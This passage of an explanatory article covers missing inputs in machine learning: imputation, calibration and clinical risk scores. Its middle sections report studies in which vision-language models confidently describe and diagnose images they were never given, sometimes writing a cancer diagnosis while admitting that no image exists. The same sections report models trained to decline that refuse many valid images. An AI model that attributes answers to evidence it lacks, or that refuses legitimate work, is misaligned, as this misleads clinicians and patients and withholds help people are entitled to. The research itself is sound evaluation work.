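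Ma and colleagues also prove a bound on the error with a finite amount of data. They assume that the masks fall into K groups, and that all masks in a group call for the same function of the filled features. In their example K is 2, because it matters only whether the one relevant feature is missing. If the groups are equally common and their functions equally smooth, the average squared error exceeds the lowest possible by at most about

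(K / n)^(2β / (2β + t))

where n is the number of training samples, β measures how smooth the functions are, and t is the number of inputs they effectively depend on. This leaves out constants, logarithmic factors, the cost of learning the groups and any error from imperfect training. With β = 2 and t = 4, the exponent is ½, so 10,000 samples and two groups give √(2/10,000) ≈ 0.014. If each of the million or so masks of 20 features needed its own function, K would exceed n and the bound would be useless. The bound holds for any missingness mechanism, and Ma and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

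They tested PENN against the same kind of network without the mask:

- **Simulated data.** There were four settings with 20 features and 10,000 training samples. PENN had the lower error in all four, with each of three imputation methods.
- **CT scans and handwritten digits.** One dataset had 53,500 CT slices with 384 features, and the other had 70,000 images of digits. PENN was at least comparable when values were missing completely at random, and clearly better when they were not.
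- **Credit scores.** This dataset had 100,000 samples and 304 features, of which 41 had real gaps. PENN was clearly better here too.

In the harder version of the digit test, the chance of hiding each block of pixels depended on the digit shown, so the mask itself was a clue to the answer. The tests measured squared error and misclassification, so they don't show whether PENN's probabilities are calibrated.

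### Several fills instead of one

A model trained only on complete records can still give the right probability when inputs are missing, if multiple imputation draws the missing values from their true distribution given the observed ones and averages the model's predictions over those draws. Josse and colleagues prove this for a model that is already the best possible on complete records, provided that whether a value is missing depends only on features that are always observed.

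Suppose half of the plausible values for a patient's missing inputs give a predicted risk of 95 per cent and the other half give 5 per cent. Filling them in once gives one of those two predictions, and either looks nearly certain. Averaging the predictions over many fills gives 50 per cent. Averaging the filled-in values before predicting would lose this uncertainty, just as filling with averages does. In a comparison of methods, Mertens creates 1,000 completed datasets, fits a model to each and averages the resulting probabilities.

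The accuracy of the averaged prediction depends on the quality of the imputed values. In simulations by Muller and colleagues, predictions averaged over MICE imputations approached the right probabilities only if the imputation model was also trained on the patients' outcomes.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emputation*, describe a recent way to draw such fills with a neural network:

1. The software keeps the observed values, puts random numbers in the gaps and appends the mask.
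2. The network turns this row into a full set of values, and the software keeps only the ones for the gaps.
3. New random numbers produce a new fill, so the software can repeat this as often as it likes.

To train the network, the software hides values that somebody did measure and compares the network's draws with them. The loss to minimise is

average distance from the draws to the true value − ½ × average distance between two draws

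The subtracted term rewards variety. Suppose a missing value is −1 for half of all patients and +1 for the rest. A network that always fills in 0 is a distance of 1 from the truth and has no variety, so its loss is 1. If it draws −1 and +1 equally often, its average distance from the truth is still 1, but two draws also differ by 1 on average, which lowers the loss to 0.5. Squared error would be lower for the constant 0.

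The developer must also choose an assumption about why values are missing, which determines which records the network learns from. If values are missing completely at random, the network can learn from any record with more measurements than the target mask. Under another available assumption, it learns only from complete records. For a patient with no measurements, the network's only inputs are random numbers and the mask, so the values it fills in should look like records drawn from the patients it learned from.

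Once trained, the network can fill in a single new record without the refitting that makes standard multiple imputation impractical for one patient at a time. Yang and colleagues' simulations scored the imputed values, both individually and as distributions, which does not test a classifier's confidence.

### When a blank is evidence

Imagine a hospital where doctors skip the lactate test for patients who look healthy to them, and the doctors are nearly always right. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have sepsis:

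| | Patients | With sepsis | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 400 | 94 | 23.5% |
| Not tested | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Suppose lactate is the model's only input. For an untested patient, p* is 1 per cent, so the model should be 99 per cent confident that she doesn't have sepsis. The model has no measurements for her, but the missing value reflects a doctor's judgement. Giving her the overall base rate of 10 per cent would overstate her risk tenfold.

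The effect can be much stronger. In one of Mertens's simulated settings, about 57 per cent of all patients had the outcome, compared with about 94 per cent of those missing only the first predictor and about 11 per cent of those missing only the second. Mertens chose unusually informative missingness mechanisms to expose differences between methods.

The fact that a value is missing can be evidence about the outcome. Multiple imputation misses this evidence if the prediction model doesn't receive the mask, which records which values were missing. Catoire and colleagues simulated datasets with up to 70 per cent of one predictor missing. Multiple imputation came very close to the best possible error when the gaps carried no extra information about the outcome. It did worse when they carried such information, but adding the mask brought its error back close to the best possible.

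### When the reason for the blank changes

Now a hospital with no lactate test buys the model. The lactate value is blank for all 1,000 of its patients, so the model gives each of them a 1 per cent risk of sepsis. It therefore predicts 10 cases, but there are 100. The model is 99 per cent confident in "no sepsis" for every patient and is right for 90 per cent of them. The theorems don't apply here, because they assume that values go missing in the same way in training and at use.

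Patients with measurements can get wrong predictions too. In the original hospital, everyone with a lactate result had looked ill to a doctor. If another hospital tests everybody, the model will tend to overestimate the risk for patients who have the same lactate level but look well.

A model can itself cause this kind of missingness shift. Josse and colleagues point out that a study of past data may lead to advising doctors to concentrate on certain measurements. If doctors follow this advice, those measurements will be missing less often than in the data the model learned from.

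One precaution is to predict risk from the observed values alone, without using the mask as evidence. Catoire and colleagues note that a correct prediction of this kind is unaffected by missingness shift. For an unmeasured patient, this prediction is the overall base rate, 10 per cent in both hospitals. The developer therefore gives up a much better prediction in the original hospital to be safe in the other.

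This risk is harder to learn for a patient with some measurements. The developer would need to know how often sepsis occurs among all patients with, for example, a lactate of 2, including the untested ones. Nobody knows which untested patients had a lactate of 2, so the developer can't estimate this rate from the data without further assumptions about why doctors skipped the test.

### Filling only at use

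The defence of a constant fill also fails if the developer trains on complete records and fills gaps only when the model is used, as in the eight-feature example. The model then can't learn during training that the fill stands for a missing value. Josse and colleagues illustrate this with a feature x spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an outcome whose average for a given x is x². When x is missing, the right prediction is the average of x², which is ⅓. Filling in the average of x, which is ½, gives a prediction of (½)² = ¼.

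Le Morvan and colleagues give a general estimate of this kind of error, for fills equal to the average of the missing value given the observed ones. With one missing feature it is about

½ × curvature × variance

where the curvature is the second derivative of the prediction function, and the variance is how much the missing value still varies once the observed ones are known. Here the curvature is 2 and the variance is 1/12, so the error is 1/12, exactly the difference between ⅓ and ¼. A single fill at use is therefore safe if the prediction function is nearly straight or if the observed values almost determine the missing one. For an unmeasured patient, nothing narrows down the missing values, so the variance is at its largest.

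Changing the fill value between training and use can also cause problems. If a hospital fills gaps with its own patients' average instead of the training average, the learner may no longer be able to detect which values were missing.

### Masks with few training cases

Even if nothing changes between training and use, the learner needs examples of each mask, or of masks that require similar predictions. It often has them. In 18 of the 20 datasets with missing values that Muller and colleagues examined, the ten most common masks covered more than 80 per cent of the samples. One dataset, about soybeans, has 36 features and about 68 billion possible masks, but only nine occur.

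The remaining masks are the problem, especially those with most features missing. In one of Mertens's settings, about half of the 1,000 training patients were missing at least one value, but on average fewer than one patient was missing both of the incomplete predictors. In another setting with about as many incomplete records, 335 patients were missing both. The overall amount of missing data is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn about records with the most features missing.

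Average performance can hide the resulting errors. Ma and colleagues observe that rare masks have a negligible effect on their bound, because the bound weights each group of masks by how common it is. With 10,000 training samples and the exponent of ½ from before, a group with 1 per cent of the samples has 100 cases and an error of about 1/√100 = 0.1, while the group with the other 99 per cent has an error of about 0.01. The rare group's error is ten times as large but adds only about a tenth to the average. Muller and colleagues found a similar pattern in one simulation with 50,000 training samples. Average filling with the mask misclassified 2 percentage points more patients overall than separate models did, but for two of the masks the difference was 5 points.

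For a completely unmeasured patient, the network has to learn only the base rate of sepsis for her mask, which takes few cases by the standards of machine learning. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the training data include 100 such patients, the observed rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With only five, there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of them had sepsis, and a network that fits them closely would then be almost certain that the next one doesn't either. If developers exclude empty records from the training data, as Muller and colleagues did in their simulations, the network has to extrapolate from patients who had at least one measurement.

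## How confident do networks stay when most of the input is gone?

A network that never trained on empty records still returns an output when given one, and the surest way to find out what it returns is to test it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), a Stanford-led team, tested vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to the models without any images.

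GPT-5 then checked whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. A reply that did neither counted as a mirage. Across 20 subjects, from brain scans to number plates, the tested models produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most of them. The same companies' chat apps mentioned the missing image more often, except when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

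Confidence here means unhedged wording, not a probability. With no image to look at, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and the number of people in a crowd as exactly 98. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing microscope slide as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. This resembles filling a gap in a dataset by copying from a random complete record. Each answer looks well founded, and only the disagreement between answers reveals that the image was missing.

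### Diagnoses without a scan

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a pathology image and a skin mole, 200 times each. They told the model that one image was attached, but attached none. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Nobody knows exactly how often the images that people would send with such a prompt would show disease, but most moles are harmless.

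Yes-or-no questions can produce the opposite bias, toward answering "no". *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested whether models would say a given finding was present on an X-ray they never received. Mistral-Small-4-119B answered yes to only 1.6 per cent of the questions and kept 86 per cent of its correct answers. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes to 30.5 per cent and kept 64 per cent. "No" is a good guess when most findings are absent, so these answers are close to what the base rate would suggest, but the models present them as readings of an X-ray. Gemma-4-26B declined all of these questions.

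### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six widely used benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with images. This share ranged from 60 to 99 per cent across benchmarks and tended to be highest on the medical ones.

These ratios are a little high because they include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 44 per cent correctly without the images and 61.5 per cent with them, so it kept 71 per cent of its accuracy. Random guessing would get 20 per cent, and GPT-5.1 kept 57 per cent of its accuracy above that level.

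A model that stays accurate without the image is not necessarily at fault, because the question is also an input and can make some answers much more likely than others. The right prediction is then the probability of each answer given the question. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average, so the wording of the questions evidently gave away many answers. A model can properly use such clues if it reports its probabilities accurately, but in the mirages, models attributed their answers to an image they had not been given.

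GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said that the image had been removed and instructed the model to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes, and that the more cautious one does not use clues that the other does, but they acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the prompt disclosed the missing image.

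### An invented image without an imputer

In these experiments, the image is absent and the language model continues from the text, with no separate step to impute what is missing. The result is still a definite answer that rests on values nobody measured, as with a filled-in patient record.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that the model imputes the missing image. Ordinary training data pair every question with a suitable image, so training never penalises any particular response to a missing one. They suppose that the model then behaves as if it averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question, just as the right prediction for a patient with missing measurements averages over their possible values. A proper average would produce a hedged answer, but in their account the single most likely image replaces the average,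 which causes the error. Their theory could also explain the bias towards disease, since people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy. The theory describes only the model's behaviour, because they did not observe a model constructing an image.

Their training experiments support the part about missing examples. They trained copies of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different kinds of input, with a refusal as the correct response to a black or mismatched image. The first three columns of figures show how often each copy then produced a mirage, and the last shows how often it refused a valid image:

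| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid image refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Valid and black | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

More training on valid images made the problem worse. Adding black images to the training data fixed the model's response to black images but did not improve its response to mismatched ones. A constant fill likewise works only if the network has trained on that fill. The drawback of training the model on all four kinds of input was that it then declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions it should have answered.

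Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models before this training and measured mirages on 45 to 88 per cent of black or mismatched images. These rates are probably too high, because people who checked a sample of the replies that the automatic judge had called mirages agreed with it on only about 60 per cent of them. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate fell from 45 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 28 per cent at 72 billion.

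### Later models

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including several newer than those in *Mirage*. A quarter of their samples had the right image, and the rest had a black image or a mismatched one. They report mirages as a share of all samples, so even a model that never declined could score only 75 per cent. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of invalid images:

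| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to classify the image as well |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

The first column counts replies that expressed no doubt, which can include replies that accurately describe the wrong picture. The second counts invalid images that the model classified as relevant. Although these measures differ slightly, the contrast suggests that these models can often recognise an unsuitable image when asked, but seldom mention it otherwise. Several weaker models classified most invalid images as relevant even when asked.

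Not every later test found mirages. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, reports that GPT-5 declined many questions when the images were removed. The researchers repeated 260 of these questions and allowed it to guess. GPT-5 answered 250 and got 25 per cent right, against about 20 per cent by chance, so its refusals on those questions were justified.

A small change to the prompt can determine whether a model abstains or makes a confident prediction. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini had to diagnose patients from images that were never supplied. For skin conditions, Claude was given 13 patient descriptions, 100 times each. It declined every time for nine of them, but for one it diagnosed melanoma 94 times. In 62 of those 94 replies, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that there was no image but still entered melanoma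 in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that read only this field would have received a cancer diagnosis and missed the refusal in the prose.

Newer models also make errors when only the decisive part of an image is gone. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) compares nine frontier models on medical images before and after the researchers removed the lesion:

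| Model | Reported a lesion after erasure | Reported a lesion in lesion-free images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 28% |

All nine models reported a lesion much more often in images where one had been erased than in lesion-free images, which give each model's baseline false-alarm rate. Some of the difference could be reasonable inference, because the rest of the picture might still contain signs of disease. But a 4-billion-parameter model trained on altered images reported erased lesions only 10 per cent of the time, while recognising real ones about as well as the frontier models.

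### One fact missing from a medical question

Text-only models face the same problem when a case description is incomplete. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from two medical question banks and had GPT-4.1-mini delete the most informative clue from each question. They also made versions with an option to abstain. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, are now much less capable than the best current models.

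They measured uncertainty with prediction sets. For each question, the method lists the answers the model scores as plausible, and it sets the cut-off so that the list includes the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time. A list with one answer means high confidence. Deleting the clue lengthened the lists only a little, while adding the abstain option lengthened them much more. Part of the second effect could be mechanical, because the abstain option can itself appear on the list.

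Deleting the clue barely changed accuracy, so its small effect on confidence is not clear evidence of overconfidence. A model that still gets nearly as many questions right should stay nearly as confident. Perhaps the remaining clues were enough to answer the questions, or some of the questions were in the training data.

Human annotators examined 49 altered questions that Qwen models had been given with an option to abstain, and judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on five of those 38, and on two of the other 11. The standard prompt may have discouraged abstaining, because it told the models to make their best effort and choose the correct answer. Letting Qwen models reason at length first made them abstain slightly less often.

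### Should confidence ever rise when information is removed?

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 could stay confident with 95 per cent of an image masked, even though people could recognise nothing in the remaining pixels. The researchers searched for pixels that would keep confidence high, so the result may not hold for a random 5 per cent. They also found that the remaining pixels contained real statistical clues to the class, so the confidence was partly justified on the benchmark, as with the X-ray questions.

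In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that a classifier's confidence should never increase when it loses one of its modalities, which are groups of inputs from different sources. They started with all the modalities and removed them one at a time at random until one was left, comparing the confidence before and after each removal.

Their main results cover two classifiers on five datasets. CPM-Nets handles missing modalities without filling them in, while MIWAE imputes them first. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which confidence rose after a removal, before and after the researchers added a training penalty:

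| Dataset | CPM-Nets | CPM-Nets with penalty | MIWAE | MIWAE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | 23.4 | 12.6 | 39.2 | 8.4 |
| Faces | 39.2 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 14.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.6 | 3.2 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| Birds | 2.8 | 2.2 | 23.2 | 20.2 |
| Animals | 44.4 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 8.6 |

Neither approach was consistently better, so avoiding imputation did not prevent the problem. The penalty for each comparison is

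max(0, confidence with fewer modalities − confidence with more)

If confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9 when a modality is removed, the penalty is 0.2. If confidence falls or stays the same, the penalty is zero. Training adds these penalties, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual classification error. Accuracy on complete inputs rose by roughly 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points in the main tests. The gain was sometimes larger with noisy inputs. For example, the accuracy of CPM-Nets rose from 71 to 81 per cent on the bird data with heavy noise in one of the two modalities.

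The rule is appealing, but it is wrong for individual cases. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. With no test, a calibrated model is 95 per cent confident that any given patient is healthy. Now everyone takes a test:

- For 80 patients the result is alarming, and 40 of them are ill. Confidence is 50 per cent.
- For the other 920 it is reassuring, and 10 of them are ill. Confidence in "healthy" is 910/920, or 98.9 per cent.

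Removing the test result correctly raises confidence from 50 to 95 per cent for the first group, because the alarming result was the reason for doubt. A perfect model would therefore break the rule for 8 per cent of these patients.

A calibrated model's average confidence, however, can't fall when the model gets more information. It equals the share of predictions that are right, and with more information the model can always make the same predictions as before, or better ones. In the example, this share is 95 per cent with or without the test, because a 50 per cent risk is not enough to change the prediction to "ill". If 45 of the 80 patients with an alarm were ill instead of 40, the share would be 96 per cent with the test and 95 per cent without it.

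Ma, Zhang and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem that extra modalities can't reduce the information available about the outcome. But information in this sense is also an average over all cases, so the theorem doesn't apply to individual patients.

The penalty could even do harm here. The network would incur a penalty of 0.45 for each of the 80 alarmed patients. It could avoid this by becoming 95 per cent confident about them or by lowering its confidence about untested patients to 50 per cent, but either change would make it miscalibrated. The published scores don't show how often this happens in practice, because the main results measure the quality of the probabilities only on complete inputs. The percentages in the table don't show it either, since even a high rate of rising confidence doesn't prove that a model is overconfident.

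### The deletion test

A better test removes inputs in the same way but compares confidence with outcomes. For a clinical network it would work like this:

1. Take complete records that the network didn't train on and whose outcomes are known.
2. Hide one randomly chosen feature in each record, handle the gap exactly as the software would in use, and store the prediction.
3. Hide another feature and repeat, until none is left. Run the whole sequence again with the features in different orders.
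4. For each number of remaining features, compare the average confidence with the share of predictions that were right. Then make the same comparison within narrow bands of predicted risk, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.
5. Compare the output for completely empty records with the base rate. If the software fills gaps at random, every individual output should match the base rate, not only their average.

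The earlier logistic regression with eight independent features and an intercept of 2 shows what a failure looks like when averages fill the gaps. Integrating over the hidden features gives:

| Features measured | Average confidence | Predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86% | 86% |
| 4 | 84% | 77% |
| 0 | 88% | 73% |

After losing all its information, the model is slightly more confident than it was at the start. Its accuracy at the last step doesn't reveal a problem, because 73 per cent is the best that anyone could achieve without measurements. Its prediction for the empty record is also right, since the outcome is more likely than not. Only the stated probability is wrong, and the error is visible only when that probability is compared with the base rate.

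However, hiding features at random reproduces only gaps that arise completely at random. When real gaps reflect a doctor's judgement, a network that has learned from which values are missing could seem to fail the test yet give the right answer for real patients. Checking such a network requires records that were already empty when collected, along with those patients' later outcomes.

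## What can go wrong in clinical decisions and surgical planning?

Many hospital records are incomplete from the start because nobody measures everything about every patient. On a general ward, nurses typically check vital signs every four to eight hours, and doctors order blood tests only when they see a reason to (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*). A sample may have reached the laboratory but have no result yet. A patient's history may be at another hospital whose records don't transfer. *missForestPredict*, a paper on imputing missing values at the time of prediction, gives the example of a device that fails to record or transmit its reading.

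Software creates further gaps when it divides a hospital stay into time windows. As *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* explains, a value counts as missing if nobody measured it within the window. With hourly windows, a creatinine result from 7.50 is missing from the window that starts at 8.00, unless the software carries it forward.

### Gaps in surgical risk models

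A surgeon may use a risk model to decide whether to operate, what to tell the patient and whether to book a critical-care bed. Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 190 studies that used machine learning to predict deaths and complications after surgery. Only 114 of them reported having missing data, although such gaps are ubiquitous in hospital records. Twenty-two studies dropped incomplete records, and 93 imputed the missing values:

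| Imputation method | Studies |
|---|---|
| A single simple fill, such as the average or the most common category | 45 |
| Multiple imputation | 29 |
| A machine-learning model that predicts the missing value | 12 |
| Values from similar patients | 10 |

The rows add up to 96 because some studies used more than one method. The 45 include studies that put missing answers in a separate category, which does let the model use the fact that an answer is missing. The review covers work published up to June 2023, so practice may have improved since. Only 39 of the 190 studies reported calibration, so for most of these models the published evidence doesn't show whether the outcome occurs in about 5 per cent of patients given a 5 per cent risk, even when their records are complete.

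*Risk Stratification of Patients Being Considered for Open Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair* used data from patients who had planned repairs of a swollen aorta. The records lacked the anaesthetist's fitness class for 8.8 per cent of them and information on their ability to walk for 18.1 per cent. The main analysis filled in each missing answer with the most common category. If most patients walk unaided, a frail patient whose notes don't mention walking is recorded as walking unaided.

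Some missing information is recorded as an answer before any imputation takes place. STS (2017), a training manual for the Society of Thoracic Surgeons' heart-surgery registry, told hospitals to code "no" when a patient's notes include a medical history or a consultation but don't address the question. "Unknown" is only for patients who have no clinical documentation and can't give a history themselves. The mask marks the "no" as an observed value, so a model that uses the mask, or abstains when too much is missing, would not detect the gap.

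### Scores that count a blank as healthy

Intensive-care staff use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to describe how badly a patient's organs are failing. It gives six organ systems 0 to 4 points each, where 0 means no dysfunction. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) presents the current version. For values missing on the first day, "the general recommendation is to score these as 0 points", although the paper allows other rules for specific purposes.

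SOFA-2 is a simple sum, not a neural network, so the effect of a blank is easy to follow. Suppose a man arrives in intensive care at night. He is awake, his blood pressure is adequate and his oxygen level is slightly low. His blood sample is still in the laboratory, and three of the six components depend on it:

| Organ system | Actual state | Points once results arrive | Points while they are pending |
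|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Fully alert | 0 | 0 |
| Circulation | Mean pressure 75 mmHg, no drugs | 0 | 0 |
| Lungs | Oxygen ratio 280 mmHg | 1 | 1 |
| Liver | Bilirubin 4 mg/dL | 2 | 0 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine 2.5 mg/dL | 2 | 0 |
| Clotting | Platelets 90,000 per µL | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **1** |

In three of the patient groups used to validate SOFA-2, about 2 per cent of patients with a score of 1 died in intensive care, compared with about 15 per cent of those with a score of 7. A total of 1 doesn't show whether a patient's blood results were normal or missing.

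The rule is well justified for patients as a group. Of about a million patients in the SOFA-2 data, only 116,481 had every component measured, and 19.3 per cent of them died, compared with 8.2 per cent of the rest. Doctors evidently measured more in sicker patients, so a missing value often did mean that nothing looked wrong. But so many patients had incomplete records that they still accounted for about three quarters of all deaths.

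*Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* compared multiple imputation with a rule that assumes missing values are normal and, on later days, carries old values forward. The liver value was missing for 27.7 per cent of patients on the first day. The rule ranked patients by their risk of death better than multiple imputation did.

A score can rank patients well and still misjudge their level of risk. Among 38,411 patients admitted to one medical centre between 1994 and 2003, only 2.2 per cent had complete data for the physiological part of APACHE III, an older severity score for intensive care. Patients with more missing values were generally less sick, but on average they were sicker than their scores indicated. After adjustment for severity, each additional missing value was associated with 5.8 per cent higher odds of dying in hospital, which would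 compound to about 33 per cent higher odds for five missing values.

A score can also avoid blanks by accepting a substitute measurement. The original SOFA needs an arterial blood sample for its lung component, while SOFA-2 can use a fingertip oxygen reading instead. In *SOFA-2 reclassification*, a letter about a large intensive-care study, Kuzukıran Kocataş (2026) notes that the lung component was unavailable in 30.2 per cent of admissions under the old score and 0.26 per cent under the new one. The study counted unmeasured components as zero. Kuzukıran Kocataş argues that this may have lowered the old scores, so some of the apparent difference between the two versions could come from missing data.

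### Calculators with optional fields

The American College of Surgeons runs a public calculator that estimates a patient's risk of complications in the 30 days after an operation. It uses about 20 facts about the patient and a model built from more than 4.3 million operations. The College's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* advises surgeons who can't answer a field that "you can definitely leave it in the default setting (usually “No”)". The calculator is in use, and the College last updated its parameters in April 2026.

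When nobody knows whether a patient has heart failure, a default "No" left in place looks the same as a "No" that the surgeon chose. If most patients don't have the condition, "No" is usually right, but the errors can only make the estimated risk too low. Surgeons can raise the estimate by one or two standard deviations, but the instructions reserve this for significant risk factors that the entered predictors don't already capture.

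Heart-risk calculators more often insert an average. On the demonstration website for QRISK, which estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, the instruction for cholesterol ratio, blood pressure, height and weight is "Leave blank if unknown". Full Health Medical, a software supplier, says its version uses estimated data for the optional fields, blood pressure and body mass index, but the cholesterol ratio is compulsory. A patient with no cholesterol result could therefore get a risk estimate from the QRISK website but need a blood test before using Full Health Medical's version.

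*Why do we calculate risk?* (2021), an article for heart specialists, describes the usual substitute for a missing value as the average for a patient with similar characteristics, such as 1.1 mmol/L for HDL ("good") cholesterol. Unlike a default "No", this average can make the estimated risk either too high or too low. For a woman with a total cholesterol of 6.0 mmol/L, it gives a ratio of total to HDL cholesterol of 6.0/1.1, or about 5.5. Her estimated risk is too low if her true HDL is 0.8, which makes the correct ratio 7.5, and too high if her true HDL is 1.6, which makes it 3.75.

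### A neural network with normal values built in

VC-MAES is a neural network that hospitals in South Korea use on general wards. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care in the next six hours. It needs the patient's age and five vital signs, and can use 13 more inputs. When one of the 13 is missing, the software carries forward the last reading. If there is no earlier reading, it inserts a fixed normal value.

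A new patient with nothing but the required inputs therefore has 13 of 19 inputs filled in. Sim, in *Validation of a deep-learning-based early-warning system*, lists the values. They can be compared with the actual averages in 6,039 hospital stays in Daegu, which Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *Preserving Informative Presence*:

| Input | Value filled in | Average, patients who stayed stable | Average, patients who deteriorated |
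|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 100 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Haematocrit (%) | 45 | 35.7 | 34.6 |
| White cells (thousand per µL) | 7 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| C-reactive protein (mg/dL) | 1.5 | 2.8 | 9.4 |

The averages cover only patients who had the test. On all six inputs, the value filled in for missing data describes someone healthier than the average tested patient who stayed stable, so it is a more optimistic assumption than filling in the average.

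The assumption was mostly right in Daegu. Lactate was missing for 83 per cent of the patients who stayed stable but for only 7 per cent of the 217 who deteriorated. That works out to a risk of about 0.3 per cent for patients without a lactate result (16 of 4,866) and 17 per cent for those with one (201 of 1,173). Some patients may have been tested only after they had started to deteriorate.

Sim, Hahn and colleagues also hid all the optional inputs, so that the network had only age and vital signs and the software filled in the rest. This is close to the deletion test, but they measured ranking instead of calibration. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.918 to 0.896, but that doesn't show how far individual patients' scores fell, and alarms depend on those scores.

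They then replaced the normal values with more typical ones. Random values near the average lowered the AUROC from 0.918 to 0.883, and MICE lowered it to 0.827. The AUROC fell with random values even though they were drawn from separate distributions for patients who later deteriorated and patients who didn't, which gave the model an unfair advantage. Most of the added errors were false alarms. The average score of stable patients rose from 7.7 to 10.6, while the average for patients who deteriorated barely changed.

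Sim, Hahn and colleagues conclude that filling in normal values preserves the doctor's judgement that a test was unnecessary. At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. According to Jang and colleagues, the network was trained with the same normal values, so any other fill creates a mismatch between training and use. The experiment supports keeping the fill that a network was trained on, but it doesn't show that a network trained with MICE would do worse.

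### The same blank in another hospital

Sim, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity*, tested the VC-MAES software on 24,359 stays at a hospital in Jeonju. Only 321 stays had a lactate result. About 700 stays ended in deterioration, so even if all 321 results came from those stays, more than half of them had no result, and the software used 0.7, a healthy value, instead.

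A missing lactate result therefore indicates a different risk in each hospital. In Jeonju, the risk for a patient without a result was at least 1.6 per cent, roughly five times the figure in Daegu, although the overall risk was slightly lower in Jeonju (2.9 per cent) than in Daegu (3.6 per cent). This is missingness shift in a working product, which fills in 0.7 for a missing lactate at both hospitals, whatever the local reason it is missing.

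The network still ranked patients fairly well in Jeonju, with an AUROC of 0.86. It did about equally well for patients with many long-term illnesses (0.86) and for those with few (0.85), who had more missing tests. Sim, Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the context of the gaps matters more than the amount of data. But they grouped patients by number of illnesses, not by amount of missing data, and the two groups had fairly similar amounts missing. Creatinine, for example, was missing for 14 per cent of one group and 27 per cent of the other. The comparison is therefore little guide to how well the network ranks patients with almost no results.

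Other evidence suggests that missing inputs do reduce accuracy. Machine-learning models could still make predictions for the breast-cancer patients for whom PREDICT v3 gave no estimate, but *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* reports that the best single model performed worse for them.

### From a low score to less attention

These errors become dangerous if staff respond to a low score by watching the patient less. On a ward, this could happen in four steps:

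1. A patient looks well on arrival, and the doctor orders few tests.
2. The software fills the gaps with normal values and gives her a low score.
3. Staff see the score, give priority to other patients and don't order the missing tests.
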